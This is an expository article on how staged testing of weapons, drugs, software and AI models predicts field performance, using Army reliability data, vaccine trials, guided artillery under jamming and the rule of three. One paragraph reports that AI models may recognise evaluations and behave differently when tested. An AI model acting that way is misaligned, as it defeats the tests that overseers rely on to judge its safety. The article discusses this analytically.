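# How well staged testing predicts the field performance of new systems

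## Staged testing and what it is meant to predict

Staged testing brings a new system into use through a sequence of tests, each closer to real use or with more exposure than the last, with a decision after each to go on or stop. Armed forces buy weapons this way, and drug companies, software firms and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models have their own versions. Testing is staged because cheap, safe tests are unlike real use, while realistic ones are expensive and can hurt people. Each stage therefore serves as a forecast, and a good result counts as a reason to expect good field performance. Field performance is how the system does in ordinary use after release, with its real users, surroundings and opponents. Many systems have both test results and a history of use, so these forecasts can be checked.

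### The stages

The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) describes the American procedure for testing weapons, which is among the most formal. Developmental testing takes place during design and covers components, simulations and engineering trials of the whole system, usually with a script and expert operators. Operational testing gives a production-like system to typical users under conditions meant to resemble combat. Formal decision points, called milestones, separate the phases. At one of them, officials decide how many units to allow in a small first run before operational testing ends. By law, a major programme may not grow beyond that run until the initial operational test is complete. An independent Pentagon office, which Congress created in 1983, reports whether the test was adequate and whether the items are effective and suitable for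 combat. Full-rate production can then begin, with further operational tests in its early stages. The council noticed that many officials had come to see the operational test as a final examination that a weapon passes or fails. It distinguished this from a "go/no go" decision, which leaves room for more testing or development.

Drug trials run through numbered phases. In phase 1, researchers give the compound to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find out what doses they tolerate. Phase 2 tests it in up to a few hundred patients and looks for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of randomly assigned patients. If the regulator approves the drug, doctors start prescribing it to people the trials left out, such as the very old or those with several illnesses, and surveillance after approval collects reports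 of harm from that much larger population.

A software firm can move faster because it can withdraw a release. Engineers first run the new version offline on stored inputs and check the output. They then switch a small share of users to it, perhaps one in a hundred, and compare their error rate with everyone else's. If nothing goes wrong, they raise the share until everyone has the new version. Developers of AI models borrow from this process and add other stages. They score the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, and run adversarial testing, in which people or other models try to provoke harmful behaviour. The model then goes to staff for internal use, then to selected customers, and finally to general release.

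These sequences look similar in outline, but their late stages differ a good deal. A test on a random one per cent of a website's users samples real field conditions. In peacetime, a weapon can be tested only in simulated combat, because testers have no real combat to sample.

Sometimes a system is deployed before it is tested realistically. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration decided to deploy a ground-based defence against long-range missiles that had not yet faced a realistic test. Officials argued that nobody could test so large a system realistically without first building it. *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) found that the promised learning did not happen. Each flight test was also a public demonstration, and after a series of failures the agency in charge moved to easier tests. Officials had made the same argument for an earlier American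 system, Safeguard, which entered service in October 1975 and closed within months.

### Four things a test can predict

People may use a test result to forecast which kinds of failure will occur, which of two systems is better, whether a rate will rise or fall, or what the rate will be. Evidence that is ample for one of these forecasts can be nearly useless for another.

Engineers need to see a kind of failure only once to learn that it can occur. *Epistemological Chicken* describes bird tests for jet engines, which serve this purpose. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new engine, engineers launch birds into it while it runs: one four-pound bird (eight pounds for very large engines), a volley of eight weighing a pound and a half each, and a volley of sixteen weighing three ounces each. The engine must not break up, catch fire or throw blade fragments through its housing,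 and the operator must be able to shut it down. An engine that sheds blades on the stand could shed them in the air, whatever the odds. Engineers learn less from a pass, since it covers only birds of those weights in those numbers.

Comparing two systems takes more evidence, but the test conditions can be much less realistic. If artificial conditions help both systems equally, they don't change the difference between them. Phase 3 trials rely on this. Their patients may be healthier than those doctors will later treat, but the difference between the treatment and control groups can still carry over to ordinary practice.

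Predicting whether a fault's rate will rise or fall is a narrower task than predicting which system is better, because a new version can improve overall while one fault becomes more common. Road trials of driver-assistance technology show how researchers can predict the direction of a change without measuring the rate itself. According to *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies*, such trials involve 20 to 200 vehicles or drivers, and some last several months and cover more than a million kilometres. Even so, crashes generally do not occur in them, so researchers count near-crashes and compare the fleet that has the technology with one that lacks it. Fewer near-crashes suggest fewer crashes, provided the two rise and fall together, but researchers cannot get the crash rate from a trial with no crashes.

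Many decisions still depend on that last number. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations will give it about ten times a day if it holds ten million daily conversations. A commander deciding how many interceptors to fire at one warhead needs to know the chance that each will hit.

The flight tests of the American missile defence exposed faults but gave little evidence of how well it would work in a war. In 1999 and 2000, one of three attempts to hit a target succeeded. A fault in the plumbing that cooled the infrared seeker caused one miss, and the other occurred because the interceptor's "kill vehicle" never separated from its booster. The one-in-three result was no estimate of the hit rate in a war, because in tests of this kind the defence typically knew the target, its decoys, and the time and direction of the attack beforehand. Spinardi remarks that even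 three hits out of three would hardly have made the case for deployment. The general who ran the programme said openly that the flights were meant to show that a direct hit was possible, and that they did little to test whether the interceptor could tell a warhead from a decoy.

### Projection

In 1993 Trevor Pinch, a sociologist of technology, gave the name "projection" to the step from "it worked in the test" to "it will work in use". He argued that projection rests on judging the two situations similar. No test is identical to use, so somebody has to decide which differences matter, and arguments about tests are very often about that decision. For example, critics of missile defence denied that the October 1999 interceptor flight resembled an attack, not that the interceptor had hit something.

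Pinch sorted tests by when they happen. Prospective testing comes before a technology is in use, and engineers project forward from the results to how the technology will perform. Every stage of testing before release is prospective. Current testing checks a technology already in service, such as a pilot's instrument check before take-off, and people project from the check to whether the whole machine works. Retrospective testing follows a failure, when investigators recreate the conditions and project backwards to what went wrong. This projection also depends on similarity, because the part tested in the laboratory must resemble the part as it was on the day of the accident.

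Donald MacKenzie, who studied how the United States tested the accuracy of its nuclear missiles, argued that neither logic nor reality fully explains why people accept most test results as fact, and that the shared practice of accredited specialists explains the rest (quoted in Marres and Stark, 2020, *Put to the Test*). Marres and Stark object that this account leaves little room for the places where tests happen and how tests change them. They add that people sometimes recognise a situation as a test only afterwards. MacKenzie is probably right about how test results win acceptance, but that does not make all agreements among specialists equally good, because later field records can show that specialists were wrong to judge a test similar to field use.

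A related worry arises in AI evaluation. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) discusses "projectibility", a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, not from Pinch. He starts from the fact that the same results fit several descriptions. Suppose a model does well on legal questions that come with the relevant text attached. It may have shown general legal reasoning, or only skill at questions that come with their text. Both descriptions fit every marked answer, but they lead to different predictions about how the model will do when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires a search for current law. A thousand more questions of the original type may not show which description is right.

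Reynolds also finds that individually sound studies can fail to form a chain of evidence when one study's end point is not the next one's starting point. One study may measure a bare model, another a product built on it, and a third the memos lawyers produce by correcting the product's drafts. Reynolds notes that vendors of legal-research tools advertised their products as free of hallucinations (confident inventions) because of how they had built them, and a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Staged testing can have the same problem when a result at one stage is used to justify moving to the next and nobody has checked that both stages concern the same system, users and outcome.

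### Where the gap comes from

Judgements of similarity become easier to examine once one divides use into conditions. Let c stand for a kind of condition, such as a type of ground, of patient or of request. Write p(c) for the share of the test that fell in that condition and q(c) for its share of field use; together these shares make up the mix of conditions in each place. Write t(c) for the failure rate the test found in that condition and f(c) for the rate in the field. The overall test rate T is the sum of p(c)·t(c), the overall field rate F is the sum of q(c)·f(c), and the gap between them is

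$$F - T = \sum_c \big(q(c)-p(c)\big)\,t(c) \;+\; \sum_c q(c)\,\big(f(c)-t(c)\big)$$

The identity holds because q(c)·t(c) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The left-hand sum is the mix term, which reflects that the field contains more of some conditions than the test did. The right-hand sum is the rate term, which reflects that the system does better or worse in the field under the same condition. Statisticians who study why predictive models deteriorate use the same split. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) calls the two parts covariate shift and outcome shift, and searches for subgroups in which either one seriously harms performance, since an average can hide such subgroups.

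In an invented example of the mix term, a vehicle breaks down at the same rate on each type of ground in the test as in the field, but the testers drove it mostly on smooth ground.

| Ground | Share of test hours | Share of field hours | Failures per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 90% | 20% | 1 |
| Rough | 10% | 80% | 5 |

The failure rate per 100 hours is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 in the test and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 in the field. The field rate is three times as high, although the measurements are correct and the vehicle is the same. Reweighting means recomputing a test result as if its conditions had occurred in the proportions expected in the field. Here it closes the whole gap, so anyone who knew the field proportions could have forecast 4.2 before release.

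The mix of terrain can also reverse a comparison between two vehicles. Suppose a rival vehicle fails twice per 100 hours on smooth ground and three times on rough. It looks worse in the test, with 2.1 failures per 100 hours against the first vehicle's 1.4, but it does better in the field, with 2.8 against 4.2.

Now suppose that tired crews and skipped maintenance raise the first vehicle's field rates to 1.5 on smooth ground and 6 on rough. The field rate becomes 5.1, and reweighting still yields 4.2. The missing 0.9 is the rate term, and no rearrangement of the test data will reveal it. (One could also weight the rate differences by the test shares and the mix differences by the field rates. The total would stay at 3.7 while the parts moved from 2.8 and 0.9 to 3.15 and 0.55. The version above is handier because its mix term needs only test rates and an estimate of field shares, both available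 before release.)

Much of the Pentagon's policy on operational tests, quoted in the Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing*, can be read as an effort to keep the rate term small. Typical users operate and maintain the system under simulated combat stress. The test articles have the same parts and software as the first production run, and the manufacturer's employees may take part only as far as they would in combat. Developmental tests lack most of these safeguards, and American weapons have often broken down more in the operational test that followed. Test results, unlike a crew's experience in the field, also depend on which failures testers agree to count. The National Research Council describes "scoring conferences" of about six to eight people, including the programme manager's representatives, who decide whether a possible failure enters the main evaluation.

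AI models add a complication because some can recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. Whether this makes the test less predictive depends on what makes the model suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If the same tasks come up in the same proportions in real use, an odd task would probably cause the same suspicion there, so the test would still be a reasonable guide. Clues found only in the test environment may make the model behave differently in the test than in real use.

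The formula also assumes that every field condition appeared in the test. Where p(c) is zero, there is no t(c) to reweight. Suppose a tenth of the vehicle's field hours shift from rough ground to deep mud, where it fails 20 times per 100 hours. With the original rates elsewhere, the field total is 5.7 failures per 100 hours, including 2 from mud that nothing in the test indicated. Testers may know which conditions they are leaving out. The National Academies' *Use of Experimental Design in Operational Testing* lists terrain, weather, types of attack and countermeasures among the conditions that matter, and notes that budget and schedule often limit control over them. One statistical approach, in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), is to compare the two sets of rates on a mix of conditions between the test's and the field's. This keeps the comparison within each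 condition fair, but it cannot supply a failure rate for mud.

The remaining source of error is chance, which has the largest effect when test hours are divided most unevenly between conditions. Suppose the vehicle's test lasted 100 hours and failures occur independently of one another. The testers should expect 1.4 failures, yet about one such test in four would see none. Only ten of the hours were on rough ground, where they should expect half a failure and would see none about six times in ten. Reweighting would then forecast no breakdowns on rough ground, where the vehicle will spend four fifths of its time. The rule of three says that n trials without a failure leave a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, so ten hours without a failure are consistent with up to about 30 breakdowns per 100 hours. Moving forty hours from smooth ground to rough would raise the expected number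 of rough-ground failures from 0.5 to 2.5 and cut the chance of seeing none to about one in twelve.

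## When test conditions differ from conditions of use

### Forty-four Army systems

Large American weapons usually go through a developmental test and then an operational one, so analysts can compare two results for the same design. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) compares them for 44 major Army systems, covering 1995 to 2004, from a database built by the Army Test and Evaluation Command. A system qualified if it had results from both kinds of test, both results used the same measure (some version of the mean time between failures), and the two tests came fairly close together. The last requirement matters because engineers keep changing a design, and after a long interval nobody could separate the effect of new conditions from that of new parts.

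Each bar in the chart shows the logarithm of a system's reliability in the developmental test divided by its reliability in the operational test, so a system that did equally well in both has a bar of zero height. A truck that averaged 200 hours between failures in the developmental test and 100 in the operational test has a ratio of two, and its bar points up. If the figures were reversed, the bar would be the same length but point down. Red bars mark systems that met their reliability requirement in the developmental test but missed it in the operational test, and brown bars mark the reverse. The panel concluded that developmental tests often give optimistic estimates and that operational estimates tend to be "considerably lower". It did not derive a correction factor from the chart, but recommended that the Pentagon collect more such pairs of results so that statisticians could model the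 gap.

The 44 systems chosen this way are not a random sample. They exclude programmes that the Army cancelled before operational testing and programmes whose developmental and operational tests used different measures. Managers also tend to send a system on to operational testing after a good developmental result. Some good results are due to luck, so the operational result would tend to be somewhat worse even under identical conditions.

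The panel nevertheless attributed the gap mainly to conditions and named four likely causes. Developmental tests use highly trained operators, leave out enemy systems and countermeasures, and follow a script, with the operators often knowing what will happen next. Some of the system's functions also exist only as a model or simulation at that stage, which the panel thought might explain why faults in the connections between components, or with other systems, often first appear in the operational test. In the gap formula, highly trained operators and scripts change the failure rate within a condition, while leaving out enemy systems and countermeasures removes whole conditions from the test.

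Some of these causes are easy to remove. The panel saw "often no reason" for an operator to know the exact sequence of events in advance. It suggested lending early versions, especially of software, to ordinary units, which would report any problems. Simulation could reproduce some of the strain that evasive manoeuvres put on a vehicle. Unfinished functions are harder to deal with. To address them, the panel wanted a realistic test of the complete system before the contractor delivers it for developmental testing.

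The panel also criticised how testers report results. Requirements usually specify an average over all the expected environments, so testers commonly report one pooled figure. If a device fails often in high heat and seldom at ordinary temperatures, the people who could fix the fault cannot see it in the pooled figure, and neither can commanders who could keep the device out of hot places. Analysts also cannot reweight a pooled figure for a different mix of conditions, because they would need a failure rate for each condition.

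### The turret

Paul Ellner, of the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity, gave the panel's workshop an example in which testers did have the separate rates, for a vehicle with a turret. In the developmental test, the contractor's technicians operated the vehicle while it stood still and drew electricity from the base. In the operational test, soldiers drove it and ran the turret on the vehicle's own power.

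Turret problems made up 8% of the failure rate in the developmental test. When analysts reweighted the results to match the mission profile, the Army's description of how it expects to use the vehicle, the turret's share rose to 23.9%. In the operational test it was 60.4%. In percentage points, reweighting closed about 30% of the gap between the two tests. Shares are awkward to compare, though, because more turret failures also raise the total. The ratio of the turret's share to the share of all other failures is a cleaner measure.

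| Estimate | Turret's share of the failure rate | Turret failures per 100 other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Developmental test as run | 8% | 9 |
| Developmental test, reweighted | 23.9% | 31 |
| Operational test | 60.4% | 153 |

Reweighting multiplied the turret's failures, relative to those of the vehicle's other parts, by about 3.6. That left a further factor of about 4.9 that reweighting did not account for. If the other parts also failed more often once the vehicle was moving, the turret's own failure rate rose by more than this factor of 4.9.

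Reweighting could correct for how much the missions would use the turret, but not for the effect of vehicle movement on it, because the developmental test included no turret hours on a moving vehicle to reweight. The movement, the power supply and the crew all changed at once, so the testers could not tell from these figures which change contributed most to the gap. To separate the effects, they would have had to vary these conditions in a planned set of trials. Ellner chose this vehicle to make a point, so it doesn't indicate how much of the gap reweighting normally closes. It does show that a careful adjustment using the right mission profile can greatly improve a forecast and still leave it badly wrong.

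Ellner attributed the general pattern to two effects. The operational test produces kinds of failure that never occurred in the developmental test, and it makes some of the shared kinds more frequent. Programme managers can allow for the second effect by requiring more reliability in the developmental test than the system will finally need, but they cannot require more than 100%. If the developmental test cannot provoke the turret's main fault, engineers could fix every failure they see and the turret would still break down in the field.

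His first remedy was to design the developmental test so that each hour puts as much stress on the system as an hour of a real mission. He also proposed combining the test data with the gaps found in earlier systems of the same type, so that a new vehicle's forecast would start from the record of past vehicles. The panel supported both ideas but doubted that the second was ready. It thought the one published method it knew of was too limited because it adjusted only a single parameter. The design also changes between tests, which accounts for part of any past gap. According to the National Research Council, only case studies that compare these forecasts with reliability in the field would show whether the method works.

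Even an operational test predicts field performance imperfectly. It is short and uses only a few vehicles or missiles, so it seldom reveals metal fatigue, ageing or the effects of long exposure to weather. The panel wanted the Pentagon to track reliability after fielding, including for units with new parts or suppliers, and to use those records to plan later tests.

### Recent operational tests

Poor reliability in operational tests was common when the panel was working. Fries, Cherry and colleagues (2015), in *Summary of the National Research Council Report on "Reliability Growth"*, reported that half of the 52 major systems assessed between 2006 and 2011 by the Pentagon's test office, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), had failed on reliability.

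DOT&E's own reports from the period give the same explanation as the panel. In the fiscal 2008 report, its director complained that developmental tests of software too often resembled a "feasibility demonstration", in which developers show that a product can work under one set of circumstances. Some developers had assumed that military software would run as it would on the public web, although many military users have little bandwidth and send heavily encrypted messages over satellite links. The office found two of eight systems unsuitable for combat that year, compared with half the year before. The director thought this might be an improvement but was too early to call a trend.

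According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office judged 77 of 159 systems (48%) operationally suitable in fiscal years 2016 to 2024. In fiscal 2025 it judged 3 of 13 suitable, two partially suitable and eight unsuitable. Suitability covers more than reliability, and the ten systems that fell short had problems with hardware and software reliability, availability, safety and training. If each of the 13 systems had had the earlier 48% chance of passing, three or fewer would have passed about 6% of the time, so the drop may be partly due to chance or a harder batch of systems. The long-run rate is firmer evidence. About half of the systems that reached operational testing were not suitable for use as they stood.

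The Next Generation Jammer, one of the 2025 systems, is a pod that Navy aircraft carry to disrupt enemy radar. FlightGlobal quoted the office's finding that the pod performed as well as the older jammer on outdoor ranges, and in some cases better. The office still called it unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because of poor reliability.

In the same annual report, the office rated the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, much as in earlier years. The reasons for the lower ratings included test articles that differed from what the forces would receive and ranges that did not allow realistic missions.

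The office that makes these judgements has since become much smaller. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop redundant work and anything the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. Hegseth expected the change to save $300 million a year and get weapons to the forces faster. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that the remaining staff had taken on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields where they lacked expertise, such as electronic warfare. Staff told the auditors that this raised the risk of weapons reaching the forces with undocumented shortfalls.

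The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell from 265 to 173 within a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). It had never been below 237 between fiscal 2021 and 2024. Breaking Defense gave 173 as the number before the cuts, but DOT&E counted 173 at the end of September 2025, and a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) gives the same two totals as Military Times. Some programmes left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Military Times also noted that the auditors had identified a risk, but no weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office had missed.

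### A vaccine trial and the variants that followed

Test conditions can also match the field well at first but later stop matching it. The Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine is a good example because researchers measured its protection repeatedly, first in a trial and then in whole populations.

*Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports the vaccine's phase 3 trial. Researchers randomly assigned about 43,500 people to two doses of vaccine or placebo and counted symptomatic Covid-19 cases, starting a week after the second dose. There were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Efficacy is one minus the ratio of the two groups' risks. Because the groups were almost the same size, it was about 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

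An efficacy figure compares vaccinated with unvaccinated people, so it could carry over to countries with more or less virus in circulation than the trial sites had, and at first it did. *BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine in a Nationwide Mass Vaccination Setting* (Dagan, Barda and colleagues, 2021) used the records of Israel's largest health fund to match nearly 600,000 vaccinated members with the same number of unvaccinated members of similar age, sex and health. It estimated 94% protection against symptomatic disease from a week after the second dose. Ordinary clinics gave these vaccinations quickly, to patients who had not volunteered for an experiment. Matching cannot rule out every difference between people who seek a vaccine early and people who wait, but such close agreement with the trial would be unlikely if the trial had been a poor guide.

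After the virus changed, *Effectiveness of Covid-19 Vaccines against the B.1.617.2 (Delta) Variant* (Lopez Bernal, Andrews and colleagues, 2021) compared vaccination rates between people in England with symptoms who tested positive and those who tested negative. *Covid-19 Vaccine Effectiveness against the Omicron (B.1.1.529) Variant* (Andrews, Stowe and colleagues, 2022) used the same design.

| Setting | Protection against symptomatic disease after two doses | Source |
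|---|---|---|
| Phase 3 trial, 2020 | 95% | Polack and colleagues |
| Israel, winter 2020–21 | 94% | Dagan and colleagues |
| England, Alpha variant | 94% | Lopez Bernal and colleagues |
| England, Delta variant | 88% | Lopez Bernal and colleagues |
| England, Omicron, 2 to 4 weeks after second dose | 66% | Andrews and colleagues |
| England, Omicron, 25 weeks or more after second dose | 9% | Andrews and colleagues |

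Both the variant and the time since vaccination had changed since the trial. The first Omicron figure is for people who had recently had their second dose, as the trial's participants had, so the fall from about 95% to 66% is mostly due to the variant. The further fall to 9% came with time since the dose. When regulators first acted on the trial, it provided little evidence about the effect of time, because half the participants had been followed for less than about two months. Its later results, reported in *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (Thomas, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), showed efficacy falling from 96% in the first two months after the second dose to 84% from four months on.

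One weakness of these English estimates is that many unvaccinated people had already had Covid-19 by the time Omicron arrived. They carried some immunity, which makes a vaccine look weaker than it would in a comparison with people who had none. The result also depends on the outcome measured. In *Effectiveness of BNT162b2 Vaccine against Omicron Variant in South Africa*, Collie, Champion and colleagues (2022) estimated 70% protection against hospital admission after Omicron took over, down from 93% before. The trial had given a single figure, but a health service planning hospital beds needed a different field estimate from an employer planning for sick leave.

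None of this makes the 95% a mistake. It was a sound forecast for the strains then in circulation and for the first months after the second dose, and people who carried it beyond those conditions had no trial evidence for doing so. (The trial's size, which limited what it could reveal about rare harms, is a separate question.)

### Thirty-two drug trials

The RCT-DUPLICATE project set out to measure how closely the results of drug trials agree with results in routine care, using American insurance claims as the record of that care. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2023) tried to rebuild 32 trials from the claims. For each trial, they selected patients who would have met its entry criteria and had started either the drug under study or its comparator. They then balanced the two groups on the characteristics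 in the records and compared their outcomes.

Across the 32 pairs, the correlation between the trial's result and the result rebuilt from claims was 0.82. The two agreed on statistical significance in 75% of pairs, and the estimate from the claims fell inside the trial's 95% confidence interval in 66%. Because of chance, even an exact repeat of a trial at the same size would produce an estimate inside the first trial's interval only about 83% of the time, so the 66% reflects less disagreement than it appears to.

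The team then divided the pairs by how closely the claims had allowed them to copy the trial. In the 16 closer copies, the correlation was 0.93 and 88% of the estimates fell inside the trial's interval. In the other 16, the correlation was 0.53 and 50% of the estimates did. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the researchers made this division after the main analysis and each group had only 16 pairs. In a later analysis, *Design differences and variation in results between randomised trials and non-randomised emulations*, Heyard, Held and colleagues (2024) found that three features could plausibly explain much of the variation: treatment that began in hospital, trials that made patients stop some of their existing drugs on entry, and drugs whose effects take a long time to appear. Stopping existing drugs is a condition of the test, since patients in ordinary care would usually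 keep taking them.

RCT-DUPLICATE only partly tests whether trials predict practice, because the researchers deliberately copied each trial's entry criteria, so the rebuilt version also left out most of the very old and very ill patients whom the trial had excluded. A mismatch between the two may also come from the insurance claims, which seldom record things like smoking or disease severity, and in that case the trial could still be the better guide. The project's results support a fairly optimistic view of how well trials predict outcomes for similar patients in ordinary care, but leave open how well they do so for dissimilar patients.

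### An opponent who adapts

In war, conditions often change because the enemy deliberately responds to the weapon. Excalibur, an American 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers by GPS, had a reputation for "one shot, one target". Ukraine fired it at Russian forces that could jam GPS signals on a larger scale than any earlier opponent.

The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments, the shell's hit rate fell from more than half in early 2023 to below 10% over the following months. The assessors blamed Russian jamming. Reporters from The New York Times saw one of two Ukrainian reports and heard a description of the other, and two artillery commanders told them that Ukraine had stopped using the weapons (The Japan Times, 2024). Kyiv Post, citing The New York Times, reported that the figures covered nearly 3,000 shells fired from American howitzers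 on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, and that the hit rate fell from 55% in January to 6% in August.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, described a steeper fall. He told Congress in March 2024 that the rate had dropped from 70% to 6% in six weeks, as quoted in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). The Ukrainian assessments match his final figure, but they start from a lower rate and show the fall taking about seven months. They are the better source for the timing because they rest on direct observation of impacts.

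These figures have limits too. The Post noted the assessors' warning that crews fired far fewer shells late in the period and that many landed unobserved, so the final success rate is uncertain. The reported costs also don't match the fall in the success rate. The cost per successful strike rose about six times, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, but a fall in the success rate from 55% to 6% should raise it about nine times if the price of a shell stayed the same. The two sets of figures probably come from different counts.

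Jamming may not be the whole explanation. Kyiv Post pointed out that Excalibur needs accurate target coordinates, including height, and careful programming before firing, and that hurried crews could have made errors at either step. It added that nobody had said how close a shell had to land to count as a hit. It also reported that some guided shells from other countries had become less accurate for unknown reasons, even though they did not use GPS. Jamming is still the most likely main cause, because the fall was so large and Excalibur depends on a signal the enemy was known to be jamming.

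Other weapons in the same war suggest that the outcome depended on more than the use of GPS.

- JDAM kits, which turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, arrived in February 2023 and lost accuracy within weeks. The manufacturer supplied a more resistant version in May, Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures, and the hit rate reached its low in July. Over much of the year it still exceeded 60%.
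- The GBU-39, a small bomb dropped from aircraft, hit its target nearly 90% of the time. An adapted version launched from the ground did badly, for reasons that a Pentagon official said included jamming and logistics.

The two versions of the GBU-39 are a warning about projection, since a strong record with one way of launching a bomb told Ukraine little about another. JDAM is a warning about dates. Its hit rate depended on which side had adapted most recently, and a figure from March 2023 would have been a poor forecast for July. Even combat results can go out of date in this way. Excalibur's first months in Ukraine were field performance in the fullest sense, with real crews and a real enemy, and they forecast the following summer badly. One senior Ukrainian official expected the weapons that worked in 2024 to decline in the same way within a year. (The Patriot missile, whose record in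 the 1991 Gulf War has a section of its own, also met targets that behaved differently from those in its tests.)

A senior American defence official told the Post that the Pentagon had expected Russian jamming to defeat some precision weapons, so the jamming was foreseeable, but testers can only include it if they have the equipment. In its report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E asked for more jammers, and more kinds of them, on the ranges where it tests systems that depend on GPS, radar and data links. With enough jammers, testers could measure a hit rate at each strength of jamming and reweight the rates as conditions at the front changed. They would still have no rate for a jammer that the enemy builds after seeing the shell in use.

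## How much exposure it takes to reveal a rare failure

A test can copy the conditions of use exactly and still miss a fault because it is too small. Testers can calculate beforehand how likely a test of a given size is to catch a failure that occurs at a given rate, even though they can't know before a war how the enemy will jam a shell.

### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of every other use. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, so n uses all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, that is very close to e^(−np), and the chance of seeing at least one failure is

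$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

If a failure has probability p in each trial, testers should expect np failures in n trials. When they expect one failure, they have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. When they expect three, the chance rises to 95%.

The rule of three reverses this calculation to bound the failure rate after n trials without a failure. The chance of a clean test, e^(−np), falls to 5% when np equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate p were above 3/n, fewer than one test in twenty would be clean, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound. A clean test doesn't show whether the true rate is close to that bound, far below it, or zero.

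If a drug harms one person in 50,000, a trial that gives it to 20,000 people would have 0.4 cases on average and about a 33% chance of having any. If no cases occurred, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate would be about 1 in 6,700, which allows for up to 150 cases among a million users. At the true rate, a million users would have about 20 cases on average, and the chance of having none would be about two in a billion. A trial would need to give the drug to about 150,000 people to have a 95% chance of at least one case.

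That calculation assumes that doctors would recognise a case caused by the drug, but many drug harms look like illnesses that people get anyway. Suppose a drug causes a heart attack in one patient in 2,000, in a population where one in 200 would have had one regardless. If the drug caused an unmistakable new disease at the same rate, 6,000 patients would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. To have an 80% chance of detecting the extra heart attacks, researchers would need about 125,000 patients on the drug, even if they knew the ordinary rate exactly. They would need more if they had to measure that rate in a control group.

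### Harms found after approval

Drug trials are usually much smaller than that. Most of the trials behind American approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*. If a harm doesn't appear in 1,000 patients, that only rules out rates above about 1 in 330.

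A study followed 222 new medicines for a median of 11.7 years after approval and counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and safety communications. It found 123 such events, which affected 71 of the medicines, or 32%. The median time from approval to an affected medicine's first event was 4.2 years. Only three of the events were withdrawals, so the judgement that the medicines were worth having held up for nearly all of them, but for about a third the trials had not fully predicted the harms.

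Small trials explain only part of this. Some harms take longer than six months to appear, and some affect patients whom the trials left out. Medicines approved through the accelerated route, which accepts earlier and less direct evidence of benefit, had about twice the rate of later safety events. The study also counted regulators' actions, which depend partly on how widely doctors prescribe a drug and how closely anyone monitors it.

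The AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine is a clearer example, because one unusual harm appeared soon after rollout and researchers could estimate its rate. The trials that supported its first approvals, in Britain, Brazil and South Africa, enrolled about 24,000 people, roughly half of whom received the vaccine. In early 2021, doctors in several European countries began seeing recently vaccinated patients with blood clots, often in the brain, and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. This combination is otherwise very rare, so a handful of cases was enough to cause concern.

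By 31 March 2021 the British medicines regulator had counted 79 cases of blood clots with low platelets, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, or about one case in 250,000 doses. Pavord, Scully and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical Features of Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombocytopenia and Thrombosis*, later estimated the British rate at no less than 1 in 100,000 for people aged 50 or over and 1 in 50,000 for younger people. The regulator's early figure was lower partly because Britain had vaccinated older people first, and partly because patients fell ill one to four weeks after the dose, so the count included recent doses but not yet the cases that followed them.

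At a rate of 1 in 50,000, there was about a 21% chance of at least one case among the roughly 12,000 people vaccinated in the early trials. AstraZeneca announced on 22 March 2021 that a specific search for clots in the brain's veins had found none among 21,583 vaccinated participants in its American trial. This was accurate, but at that rate a trial of that size had only about a 35% chance of containing a case of any form of the syndrome, so finding none was the most likely result even if the vaccine caused it. The British authorities relied on the field data and in April advised that people under 30 should have another vaccine where possible.

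### Why release grows in steps

If a rare harm can be detected only by exposing many people, those people must bear the risk. Staged release limits how many are exposed at any one time. Suppose a firm with a million users first gives a new version to 10,000 of them, and each user has one chance of encountering the fault.

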